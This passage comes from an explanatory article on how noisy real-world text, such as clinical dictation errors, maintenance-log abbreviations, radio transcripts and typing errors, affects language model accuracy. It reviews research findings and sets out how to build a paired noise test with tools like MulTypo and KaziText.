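They left out reports in which every word was in the dictionary, which raised that rate. They also removed 540 reports containing terms they did not recognize, which lowered it. Those 540 reports may well have been among the hardest for a model to interpret.

Work orders are shorter still, averaging about five words in the 12,000 that Bikaun, Hodkiewicz and Liu (2024) collected from three Australian mining companies for *MaintNorm*. A typical entry is "air con belt u/s", where "u/s" means unserviceable, though in a hospital note it would usually mean ultrasound. In 63,422 words, the annotator added missing letters 10,507 times and removed surplus letters 1,377 times. Most of the missing letters come from abbreviations, since the annotation scheme treats "eng" for "engine" as a spelling to correct.

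The share of words with missing letters also differed between companies, at about 21% for one and about 14% for the other two. A model that does well on one firm's logs may therefore do worse on another's, even for the same type of vehicle. Tools built for general text have a similar problem. In *MaintNet*, Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri (2020) tried three general spellcheckers on part of an aviation maintenance log, and the spellcheckers' success rates ranged from 12% to 59%. A program that picked the closest word from a dictionary of aviation terms reached 97%.

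Software can also force staff to abbreviate. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes a month of work orders from a rice-processing plant where the description field holds only 40 characters. Technicians wrote entries such as "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng" (a bearing change on a dryer elevator) and added remarks in a mixture of English and Hindi. They usually left the symptom and cause fields empty, and some labeled a bearing replacement as preventive work while others labeled comparable jobs as corrective. Raj did not measure an error rate for these records, and tested the paper's system on synthetic ones because the plant's data were confidential. Still, with the cause field usually empty, a model asked why the elevator keeps failing would find little about the cause, even if it understood every abbreviation.

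### Dictation and the missing editor

Dictated notes let researchers compare the same text before and after editing. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at two US health care organizations. Speech recognition software produced a first version, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and the doctor reviewed and signed the result. A pharmacy or medical student, supervised by two physicians, listened to each recording repeatedly and wrote a reference transcript, which the researchers compared with every version of the note.

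| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Errors per note | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speech recognition | 7.4 | 37.6 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 2.1 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 1.5 | 7.8% |

An error counted as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interprets the note and so affect the patient's future care, either directly or through billing or a lawsuit. In one note, the software changed "Rapamune", a drug that prevents organ rejection, to "Verapamil", a heart drug. In another, it added the word "no" to a finding of an obstructed bile duct. Two physicians judged significance and agreed on about 86% of errors. Finding the errors was harder, and in a subset of 33 notes each annotator missed about a fifth of the errors the other had marked, so the published counts may be somewhat low.

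The transcription software is now about ten years old, and current products may make fewer errors. The drop in errors between the raw transcript and the signed note is more likely to last, because it comes from corrections by people who can listen to the recording or remember the patient. A language model summarizing the raw transcripts would have received about 38 errors per note, compared with 1.5 in the signed versions.

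In many hospitals, doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves, without a transcriptionist. Zhou and colleagues describe this practice but did not test it, though their counts allow a rough estimate of its effect. The transcriptionists' versions contained 41 clinically significant errors and the signed versions contained 21, so about half remained after the doctors' review. If doctors working alone also left half of the 468 clinically significant errors in the raw text, about 240 would remain, more than eleven times as many as in the signed notes. Doctors might do better than this because some raw errors are glaring, as when the software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 days" into "neck veins are evaluated", or worse if they had to find dozens of errors in one note.

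Human review also changes which errors are left. After the transcriptionist's review, the number of errors involving clinical information fell sharply, but their share of all errors rose from 15.8% in the raw text to 26.9%. Obvious mistakes in ordinary English disappeared more often than mistakes in drugs, diagnoses and test results. One signed note listed oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours "for pain", when the doctor had said "as needed for pain". Nothing in the sentence looks wrong, and the error was in all three versions, from the raw text to the signed note.

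Review also takes time. Half of the notes came back from the transcriptionist within about an hour, but half then waited more than 23 hours for a signature. A tool that plans next week's appointments can use the signed note, while one that has to warn about a dangerous drug combination this afternoon must use whatever version exists. Urgent decisions can therefore depend on noisier text even if the doctor dictated as carefully as usual.

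### Copied and rewritten text

Copying preserves errors and can make them look more reliable. Suppose a second doctor pastes the oxycodone entry into a referral letter, and a clinic then enters it in its own medication list. The model now receives the same instruction in three documents. Agreement among three records usually makes a fact more credible, but here all three come from one entry that lost a phrase. A copied statement can also become wrong with time. "The pain stopped two hours ago" is false if someone pastes it the next morning without the original date.

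Automatic rewriting can lose facts. For their air traffic dataset, Li and colleagues used a language model to turn transcripts into short descriptions. Only 71% of the descriptions mentioned the call sign, and about 52% kept the numbers. A short description can reasonably omit some details, and most of the 25 examples that the researchers inspected were faithful to the transcript. But omissions become a problem if the description replaces the transcript in the record. From an accurate description such as "The aircraft is instructed to descend", a reader can't tell which aircraft was meant or to what height it should descend.

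### Radio and telephone sound

Speech on air traffic radio is hard to recognize because the signal is poor, speakers talk fast, and many of them use English as a second language. *The Airbus Air Traffic Control speech recognition 2018 challenge* (Pellegrini, Farinas and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition that Airbus and its partners organized on such recordings. Twenty-two teams received 40 hours of transcribed speech for training and submitted transcripts of another five hours. The best team had a word error rate of 7.62%.

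That team's rate was 5.5% for controllers and 10.5% for pilots. The organizers suggest that pilots' speech was harder to recognize because they had a wider range of accents. Most of the controllers were French, and French-accented English was the most common accent in the training data. Recorded information for pilots, mostly weather forecasts with a limited vocabulary, had a rate of 5.1%.

More recent error rates are higher. Li and colleagues tested an existing version of Whisper fine-tuned on air traffic speech and measured 14.85% on 1,470 clips with human transcripts and 20.02% on a separate set of recordings. The errors often fell on long call signs and place names. The competition drew its training and test clips at random from the same collection, and its organizers concluded that the two sets were very close. The newer tests used different recordings, so their rates are not directly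 comparable with the competition's and don't show that the technology has got worse since 2018.

Published word error rates for air traffic speech are hard to compare even when they come from the same collection of recordings. The 14.85% comes from clips in a collection called ATCO2. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on a training simulator for controllers, cites 16.74% on ATCO2 for a family of tuned Whisper models. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (Wee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports 37.6% for a model from that family on the same collection. The choice of clips and the scoring rules, such as whether "2" matches "two", can both cause such differences. A word error rate is of little use to a buyer without these details.

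Sound quality is the most likely reason for another large gap. *ASTRA* reports a score of 1.19% for the same family of models on clean recordings of simulated air traffic, compared with the 16.74% on real radio. The simulated and real recordings also differ in speakers and vocabulary, so static and interference do not explain the whole gap.

People also struggle to transcribe police radio. Srivastava and colleagues collected about 62,000 transmissions from Chicago and fine-tuned an existing model on part of them, which lowered its word error rate to 27.3%. Professional transcribers' versions of the same audio differed by a median of 25.9%, and about 13% of transmissions contained a passage that a transcriber marked as unintelligible. The researchers caution that the human and machine figures are not directly comparable, because the people heard long recordings and the model was given one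 transmission at a time. If two careful listeners disagree on a quarter of the words, the "correct" transcript is uncertain, and so is any error rate measured against it.

### Whether noise rises with the stakes

It seems plausible that records get worse as situations become more serious, because people in an emergency have less time to write, callers are frightened, and radio channels are crowded. The evidence for this is uneven, but if it is true, a model would receive its worst input when mistakes do the most harm.

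Researchers have measured the effects of accent and poor sound, though rarely in isolation. Wee and colleagues, who work for Singapore's air force, tested Whisper on air traffic recordings with Southeast Asian accents. An untuned version had a word error rate of 93.4%, and a version tuned on other air traffic recordings had 55.3%. A much smaller version tuned on 37 hours of local recordings had 9.8%. That model also learned local place names and call signs from the recordings, so accent accounts for only part of the improvement. The gain did not carry over to other places, as the same small model had an error rate of 57% on ATCO2.

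However, accents and bad channels also affect routine traffic. They make a whole workplace noisier than a benchmark, but not necessarily its urgent cases noisier than its routine ones. Researchers mostly support the claim that urgent cases are noisier with arguments, not measurements. *TRIDENT* (2025), a proposal for handling Caribbean emergency calls, argues that callers under stress fall back on stronger dialect, but does not measure this. The evidence on overloaded staff has a similar gap. Carvalho and colleagues knew which of their Brazilian notes came from emergencies, at least for part of the collection, but did not report error rates by urgency.

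More serious cases don't always produce noisier records. In the dictation study, the raw error rate was 9.1% for discharge summaries, 7.0% for office notes and 5.6% for notes on operations, even though surgery is high-stakes. A surgeon dictates after the operation, often in standard phrases, so the record need not be hurried. The time available to the writer may matter more than the seriousness of the case. The comparison of Veterans' emergency and pathology notes fits this explanation, though it can't separate time pressure from the other differences between the two groups.

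A hospital could fairly easily test whether urgent cases produce noisier notes. It would take notes that the same staff wrote on the same form, group them by urgency, and count errors per 100 words in each group. Keeping the writers and form the same would remove differences in spelling ability, training and layout. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, the link between urgency and noise is a reasonable hypothesis. It is also a good reason to report results for urgent cases separately, because an overall average would hide the problem if the hypothesis is right.

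### How an average can hide urgent cases

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 phone calls in a month, 100 of them urgent. Urgent callers are brief, and their calls are harder to transcribe. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Routine calls | Urgent calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Words per call | 200 | 50 | 185 |
| Total words | 180,000 | 5,000 | 185,000 |
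| Wrong words | 9,000 | 1,250 | 10,250 |
| Word error rate | 5% | 25% | 5.5% |

The overall rate of 5.5% is close to the rate for routine calls because urgent calls, though 10% of all calls, contain less than 3% of the words.

Suppose that the right response to each urgent call depends on one word, such as "hours" in "it stopped two hours ago", and that every word in a call is equally likely to be wrong. At an error rate of 25%, the software gets that word wrong in about 25 of the 100 urgent calls. If the clinic applied the overall rate of 5.5%, it would expect only five or six. Not every such error would change the advice, but the clinic would still underestimate its risk by a factor of more than four.

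The average error rate can even improve while the rate for urgent calls gets worse. If an update lowers the rate for routine calls from 5% to 4% and raises the rate for urgent calls from 25% to 30%, the total falls from 10,250 wrong words to 8,700. Because the overall rate drops from 5.5% to 4.7%, the clinic might well install the update.

A random sample of 100 calls would include only about ten urgent ones, too few to catch this reliably. The clinic should deliberately include more urgent calls in its test and report their error rate separately. If it also wants an overall error rate, it can weight each group's rate by that group's real share of the calls.

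## How a typing error changes what a model computes

A tokenizer usually breaks a misspelling such as "chset" into fragments. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes (for English, single letters), finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large collection of text, joins it into a new token, and repeats this thousands of times. To process a new message, the tokenizer applies the same joins in the same order, so common words usually end up whole. In "chset", the "h" and "e" of "chest" are no longer neighbors, so the tokenizer can't make all the joins that normally produce "chest". It might, for example, produce "ch" and "set" instead, but the actual split depends on the model.

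A model starts with a row of numbers for each token, called an embedding, which it learns during training. The embedding for "set" reflects sentences about setting tables and sets of tools. If a typing error in "chest" produces the token "set", the model therefore starts its calculation from different numbers than it would for "chest". *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, found that tokenizers that keep words whole tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

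### How a model joins the pieces

The model combines tokens through attention, a calculation that lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. For every token i, a layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each of them a list of d numbers. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

and token i receives the sum of all the values vⱼ, each multiplied by its weight. In "It stopped two hours ago", this is how the numbers for "ago" come to reflect "two" and "hours". The weights always add up to 1, so any extra attention to the fragments of a misspelled word leaves less for the rest of the message.

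*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traces how a model reassembles a split word. Busigin and Pinter took words that Llama 2's tokenizer keeps whole, split them in two, and compared the model's activations for the split and whole versions. In the early layers, attention carries a weak signal from the first piece to the last. A feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then combines this signal with the last piece. They found the same two steps in twelve models.

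The second step can fail even when the spelling is correct. After "ad" + "vanced", Llama 2 predicted nearly the same next words as after the whole word "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance" + "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. A misspelled word is harder still, because its pieces do not form a dictionary word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) suggests why models often process misspelled words correctly anyway. They seem to have an internal lexicon larger than the tokenizer's list, which could help them recognize words in noisy text.

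Splitting text into unusual tokens does limited harm to the better models. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) kept the spelling unchanged but split the text into randomly chosen smaller tokens. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%.

### Letter errors and fillers on four benchmarks

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families, on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The models had to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choose which of two methods would work for an everyday physical task (PIQA), choose how a text continues (HellaSwag), and solve multi-step school math problems (GSM8K). A program changed 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the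 words, either by replacing one letter with its neighbor on the keyboard or by swapping two adjacent letters. Another version kept every word and added fillers such as "um" and "you know".

The table shows accuracy at the 10% level, averaged over the four models.

| Benchmark | Clean | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters | Fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 85.8% |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 63.3% | 63.4% | 79.0% |
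| HellaSwag | 61.6% | 48.0% | 46.7% | 61.8% |
| GSM8K | 68.6% | 55.7% | 44.4% | 68.2% |

Fillers changed average accuracy by less than one point, while letter errors lowered it by 7 to 24 points. When 30% of words were altered, average accuracy on GSM8K was 19% with keyboard errors and 11% with swaps, and the models did no better than guessing on PIQA.

These losses are too large to come from odd token splitting alone. When Zheng and colleagues split the GSM8K problems into random tokens, Llama-3.1-8B lost 11.7 points. In the newer study, the same model lost 27.8 points when only a tenth of the words had swapped letters. The two teams used different test set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that wrong letters do harm beyond changing how the text is split into tokens.

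### Is it the length or the fragments?

Misspelled text also takes more tokens, and longer prompts might be harder. To separate the effect of length from the effect of misspelling, Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 GSM8K problems and included a version padded with neutral words. In the table, fragmentation is their measure of how many new tokens a change introduces relative to the clean prompt.

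| Version | Tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0 | 69.4% |
| Fillers | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard errors | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

They conclude that fragmentation rather than length causes the loss in accuracy. The filler row supports their conclusion about length. Their evidence for fragmentation is the difference between padding and keyboard errors, which is two points, or ten problems out of 500. The row for swapped letters contradicts their conclusion about fragmentation, since swaps fragmented the text as much as keyboard errors did but lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

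That row also conflicts with the main experiment, where swaps at the same rate lowered the same model's score by 27.8 points on the same benchmark. Keyboard errors lowered the score by 5 points in this control, 18 in the main experiment and 38 in a later test on 100 problems. The samples and some of the prompts differ, but neither difference obviously explains so wide a range. The size of the effect of "typos in 10% of words" is therefore quite uncertain, even for one model on one benchmark.

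Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the swap row and rely more on a regression over 4,160 cases that the models had solved in their clean versions. A rise of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after adjustment for length. However, the regression pools typing error rates from 5% to 30%, and fragmentation rises with the error rate, so some of the effect may come from the number of typing errors rather than from fragmentation itself.

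The amount of fragmentation doesn't explain the effect of errors from scanning software either. On 100 GSM8K problems with Llama-3.3-70B, scanning errors in 20% of the words produced about three times as much fragmentation as swaps in 10% of the words. Accuracy was 95% on clean text, 93% with the scanning errors and 79% with the swaps. Zhu and colleagues suggest that accuracy depends on how unfamiliar the pieces are, and that scanning errors leave pieces that are familiar from training.

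### Restoring attention and content

Zhu and colleagues call their explanation attention diversion, meaning that the fragments of misspelled words draw attention away from the words that matter. In one check, the affected positions received 7.9% of the attention in the clean text and 12.1% in the misspelled text. In an example they chose to illustrate the effect, keyboard errors lengthened a problem from 48 tokens to 63, and two thirds of the attention in the layers shown went to fragments. The model's answer changed from the correct 14 to 4.

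Suppressing the diverted attention lowered accuracy, by up to 31 points on GSM8K, which suggests that the diversion is not the whole problem. The model probably needs the fragments to work out the intended word.

A further experiment separated attention from content. For 100 GSM8K problems per model, with letters swapped in 10% of the words, the researchers recorded the attention scores from the clean text and inserted them into the run on the misspelled text. In a second condition they left attention alone and replaced the embeddings of the misspelled text with those of the matching clean tokens. In a third they did both. They measured recovery as

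R = (accuracy after the change − accuracy on misspelled text) / (accuracy on clean text − accuracy on misspelled text)

so 100% means that the model regained everything it had lost, and a negative figure means that the change made things worse.

| | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to swaps | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Recovery, attention only | −41% | −25% | −59% | −164% |
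| Recovery, content only | +56% | +25% | −27% | +21% |
| Recovery, both | +71% | +54% | +45% | −50% |

Clean attention alone significantly hurt performance in every model except Mistral, and clean content alone significantly helped only Llama. Using both helped significantly in every model except Qwen, and in all the models the combined effect was better than the sum of the separate effects. Zhu and colleagues infer that the damage to attention and the damage to content are coupled, since attending to the right places doesn't help if the content there is wrong.

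This is the most informative part of the study, but its results are easy to overinterpret. Restoring both attention and content nearly recreates the clean run, so some recovery is expected. The harm from restoring attention alone may also be a side effect of the method, because a model does not normally combine the attention pattern of one text with the content of another. The results support the finding that neither repair is reliable alone, for these models and this benchmark. They leave open whether diverted attention causes errors in ordinary use, especially since the models gave the fragments more attention on BoolQ than on GSM8K but lost less accuracy on BoolQ.

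### Attempts to repair the text

The same team tried several practical repairs, mostly on 100 questions per condition with Llama-3.1-8B. A spellchecker recovered 30% of the loss from keyboard errors on BoolQ and 13% on GSM8K, but it made results worse for words with swapped letters, which it often changed to the wrong word. Warning the model that the text might contain errors lowered accuracy in all four conditions.

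Asking the model to rewrite the question first had the most uneven results. It recovered half of the loss from keyboard errors on GSM8K, but accuracy on BoolQ fell from 73% to 13% because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the question depended on. When the much larger Llama-3.3-70B did the rewriting, it completely repaired the keyboard errors on BoolQ but brought no gain in the other three conditions.

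Zhu and colleagues built a detector that used only the corrupted text to find misspelled words. It found most of them, but the correction step restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time, and accuracy did not improve significantly in any of eight tests. A wrong but fluent correction can do more harm than the misspelling because nothing marks it as suspicious.

### Does extended reasoning make it worse?

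Many current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with this feature off and at its high setting, using 100 questions per benchmark and errors in 10% of the words. The table gives the percentage points lost.

| Benchmark | Keyboard, no reasoning | Keyboard, reasoning | Swaps, no reasoning | Swaps, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
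| BoolQ | 11 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| PIQA | 16 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| HellaSwag | 6 | 23 | −3 (a gain) | 8 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 9 | 15 | 23 |
| Average | 9.3 | 14.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the damage worse. The averages support this, but for keyboard errors, most of the extra loss with reasoning comes from HellaSwag. Without that benchmark, the extra loss falls from 5.4 points to less than 2, and on PIQA reasoning halved the loss. If the runs were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 5.4 points would be about ±7 points. The runs used the same questions, so the true margin is probably narrower, but the paper does not report one.

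Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, found the opposite with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 164 GSM8K problems. Without reasoning, typos from hitting neighboring keys lowered the model's score by 6.8 points, and random wrong letters lowered it by 7.3. With reasoning, the neighboring-key typos lowered it by only 1.8 points, and the random letters did no measurable harm. But when a program had compressed the question into fewer words, reasoning increased the loss from 27.0 points to 33.5. Hu and colleagues left all numbers intact, which may explain much of the disagreement, because a model can work out a misspelled word by reasoning about the sentence but can't recover a number that appears only once.

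In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), reasoning models were mostly less robust than other models, but the benchmark tested agents with noisy users and tools, not typing errors in particular. The evidence supports the claim that extended reasoning does not reliably remove the damage from typing errors, but not the stronger claim that it amplifies the damage. GPT-5-thinking-nano, for example, still lost accuracy on misspelled MMLU questions.

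OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.4, so even the weaker claim may not hold for the newest ones. More recent tests of other models mostly report smaller losses. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), an October study of six models on French text, reports that the heaviest level of keyboard errors lowered accuracy by 0.89 to 4.02 points. Larger models lost less accuracy, but the quality of their probability estimates did not always degrade less. A clinic that sends low-confidence cases to a nurse would need to check both accuracy and the quality of the probability estimates.

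### Accuracy and robustness in 41 open models

The most accurate model on clean text may not be the most robust. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) compared 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on sorting short messages by what the user wants. To test the effect of noise, they inserted, deleted or replaced random characters in 500 voice-assistant commands, which averaged about seven words and had 60 possible labels. They focused on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean commands right.

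Typing errors lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 25.9 points, depending on the model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on clean commands, at 71.8%, but lost 11.7 points on mistyped ones. Its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 62.4% on clean commands and lost only 1.3 points. The two were almost level on mistyped commands, at about 60% and 61%, but a buyer comparing only the clean scores would have seen a nine-point lead for the older model. Converting everything to lowercase had no effect on any of the 28 models, and removing punctuation had almost none.

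Ganesh and colleagues used a single random set of errors, so the exact ranking could change with another. They also argue from comparisons between individual models and don't give a correlation across all 28. The model with the largest loss normally writes out its reasoning, and the test cut every answer off after 20 tokens, which may have contributed. Still, the gap between 1.3 and 11.7 points is large enough to show that measuring clean accuracy can't replace a noise test. *LANTERN* (2026) also found that robustness varied with both the model and the dataset, and that larger models were not always more robust.

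### Scrambled words

Despite these losses, there is evidence that strong models can handle far more garbled text. *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) scrambled all the letters within every word. GPT-4 reduced the edit distance between the scrambled sentences and the originals by 95%, and it kept most of its accuracy when answering questions from scrambled background text. Most other models of the time struggled with text this scrambled.

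English spelling is redundant, so most words remain identifiable when their inner letters are scrambled. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted the words that become ambiguous when the order of the inner letters is ignored, such as "form" and "from". These make up about 0.12% of the different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts. BERT, an older language model, chose the right word from context in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences. The rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, so accuracy would probably be lower on text that is scrambled throughout.

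### What could reconcile the findings

Redundancy protects words much better than numbers. "Swetaing" has only one plausible reading, but swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which is just as valid. Among GSM8K problems that the four open models had solved in clean form, character swaps caused wrong answers in 77% of cases when they changed a number and in 33% when they did not. After the analysis accounted for whether a number was changed, neither the share of affected tokens nor the amount of diverted attention predicted failure. Zhu and colleagues found that performance fell by 21.0 points when they damaged the relevant part of a math problem and by 2.5 points when they damaged an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

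When a typing error changes a number in a problem, a model may correctly solve the new problem and still get no credit, so some of the reported loss is not a failure to process misspelled text. The misheard "two days" in the chest pain message is the same kind of error. When Hu and colleagues protected the numbers, swapped letters lowered five models' scores on GSM8K by an average of 1.9 points, compared with 24 in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Changed numbers can't be the whole explanation, because the two studies also chose their words and prompts differently, and Zhu and colleagues found sizable losses on benchmarks with few numbers.

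The error rate also matters, but accuracy does not fall in proportion to it. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, accuracy stayed about level until roughly 12% of the words contained an error and then fell steeply. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much harm as one error in each of 50%, because a model may be unable to recognize a word with three wrong letters. Fillers follow a similar pattern. The few that Zhu and colleagues added were harmless, but Hu and colleagues added about nine per question and measured a loss of 2.6 points. In a small sample, however, more errors do not always lower scores. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) found this with three models and a typing error in every second to fourth word.

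One misread word can do more damage in a math problem than in a yes-or-no question about a long passage. A math problem usually gives each quantity once and every later step depends on it, while a long passage often has evidence for the answer in several places. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) likewise found larger performance losses in mathematical reasoning than in simpler classification.

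The mistyped chest pain message has errors in six of its 33 words, or 18%, which is above the range where Hu and colleagues found little harm. But each error is a small slip, and the patient's age and both times are intact, so a good model still has the information it needs. Suppose instead that the only error is a key that registers twice, turning "2 hours ago" into "22 hours ago". Only one word in 33 is wrong, and the tokenizer may not split it. Yet under the NICE guideline, this error changes the recommended response from emergency referral to same-day assessment.

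## How to build a paired noise test

A paired noise test gives a model the same case in a clean and a noisy version and compares the two answers. Because each case is compared with itself, it doesn't matter that some cases are harder than others. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether typing errors change which patients its model refers as emergencies. It could proceed as follows.

1. Choose cases with trusted answers. Clinicians agree on the right response to each clean message before anyone runs the model. The set should include borderline cases, because *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* found that noise mostly overturned correct answers that the model had barely preferred to the runner-up.
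2. Choose a noise source that matches the setting. Typed messages need typing errors. Phone calls need errors from real speech recognition software, which testers can provoke by adding noise to the audio.
3. Set the error rate from measured data, ideally a sample of the clinic's own messages.
4. Generate the variants, preferably several for each case. In the French study, the heavier version of each text kept every error from the lighter one and added more, so any further change in the answer came from the added errors.
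5. Check that the correct answer still holds. A clinician who has not seen the clean message reads the noisy one and gives the right response. If it differs from the original answer, the variant does not belong in this test.
6. Run the clean and noisy versions with the settings the clinic really uses, in mixed order. If the provider updates the model halfway through, the update then affects both versions.
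7. Run the clean version again. The share of answers that change is the resampling baseline.
8. Compare the answers case by case.

### MulTypo: imitating the keyboard

MulTypo is a program that imitates typing errors in 12 languages, each with its own keyboard layout. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* introduces the program and uses it to test 18 open models.

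The tester sets the share of words that should contain an error. MulTypo then picks words at random, but favors long ones. If |w| is the number of letters in a word w, its chance of selection is

P(w) = √|w| / (sum of √|u| over all words u in the text)

so a nine-letter word is three times as likely to get an error as a one-letter word. Letters toward the middle or end of the word are more likely targets than the first ones. After each error, MulTypo halves that word's weight, which spreads the errors over the text.

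MulTypo replaces a letter with a neighbor on the keyboard, adds a letter, drops a letter, or swaps two adjacent letters in a word. It swaps letters only if a touch typist would type them with different hands, because such swaps often happen when the hands are mistimed. It can turn "tight" into "tihgt", but not "chest" into "chset", because the left hand types both "e" and "s". It doesn't change numbers, including number words such as "three".

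To check whether the errors look human, the researchers showed people 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a version that did not account for keyboard layout. English raters judged an average of 10.0 of the 15 MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the others. MulTypo scored significantly higher in every language tested except Arabic.

The researchers then put errors in 10%, 40% or 70% of the words in five kinds of test, including simple inference, school math and translation. The table shows how much of their clean score the instruction-tuned models lost when 10% of the words had errors.

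| Model family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 9.9% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 9.5% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 5.7% | 8.2% | 5.7% |

Larger models lost less of their score in two families, but not in Qwen. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised scores but didn't make models more robust, and neither did adding worked examples to the prompt. The effect of noise varied greatly by language. At the 10% noise level, the Gemma models lost 11.9% of their score in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but gained 2.0% in English, so a clinic with many Russian-speaking patients can't rely on a test in English.

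MulTypo's errors may be too mild. The researchers compared three sources of errors using one Gemma model and four languages. These are its scores on school math problems:

| Words with errors | Random changes | Wikipedia errors | MulTypo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40% | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70% | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Their figures show the highest score with MulTypo in 12 of 15 comparisons across the five tests, although they describe its effect as generally lying between the other two. Some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that means something else, which probably explains part of the gap. Even so, a small drop in score under MulTypo is weak evidence that a model will cope with real misspellings.

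MulTypo also covers only physical keyboards. It does not simulate touchscreens or autocorrect, which can turn a typo into a different real word, and it does not support languages such as Chinese that people type through an input method. People who spell by sound also make errors that have little to do with key positions.

### KaziText: estimating errors from corrected text

In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) describe KaziText, a program that counts how often a group of writers makes each of eight kinds of error. It takes the counts from texts that annotators have corrected by hand and stores them as a profile of the group. The eight kinds are errors in accents, capitals, spelling, prefixes and suffixes, punctuation, spaces, word order, and common words or phrases, such as writing "a" for "the".

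Error rates in the profiles differ so much between groups that any single rate would be unrealistic for most of the writers. Annotators corrected 4.7% of the words and punctuation marks in essays by native English-speaking students, 15.6% in Czech web discussions, and 22.1% in Czech essays by second-language learners.

KaziText also measures how much the error rate varies between sentences and reproduces that variation by drawing a new rate for each sentence it alters. Some sentences therefore get many errors and others few or none. Testers can raise or lower the overall rate and switch kinds of error on or off. Náplava and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random sets of errors, which shows how much a result depends on where the errors happened to fall.

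They found that performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of errors, up to 30% of words. Profiles with different mixes of errors did similar damage at the same error rate, so they concluded that the amount of noise matters far more than its type. That is probably too broad, because all their profiles mix several kinds of error and so are more alike than, say, fillers and swapped letters. The effects of those two differed by more than 20 points in one of the tests by Zhu and colleagues. Type mattered in their own results too. Removing all accents from informal Czech lowered translation quality by about 10 BLEU points, and wrong capitals were especially harmful when the task was to find names. The systems they tested were also much older than current models.

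KaziText can imitate errors that MulTypo can't, including wrong word endings and missing punctuation, but it doesn't account for keyboard layouts. It also needs corrected text by writers similar to the system's users. Most of the text it draws on comes from language learners, and the English collection by native speakers contains only 988 sentences. A hospital could build its own profile from drafts and corrected notes, after separating error corrections from other edits.

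For the clinic, MulTypo is a reasonable source of typing errors, and KaziText is better for patients who write in a second language. Neither produces the abbreviations common in clinical notes, so a tool that reads clinical notes should be tested on real ones.

### What to measure

Suppose the test has n cases. For case i, let yᵢ be the correct answer, cᵢ the model's first answer to the clean version, rᵢ its answer on a rerun of the clean version, and vᵢ its answer to the noisy version. A statement in square brackets equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

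| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (1/n) Σ [cᵢ = yᵢ] − (1/n) Σ [vᵢ = yᵢ] |
| Flip rate, F | (1/n) Σ [vᵢ ≠ cᵢ] |
| Resampling baseline, B | (1/n) Σ [rᵢ ≠ cᵢ] |
| Flip rate above baseline | F − B |
| Harmful-direction flip rate | (1/m) Σ [cᵢ = refer and vᵢ = do not refer], over the m cases that need referral |
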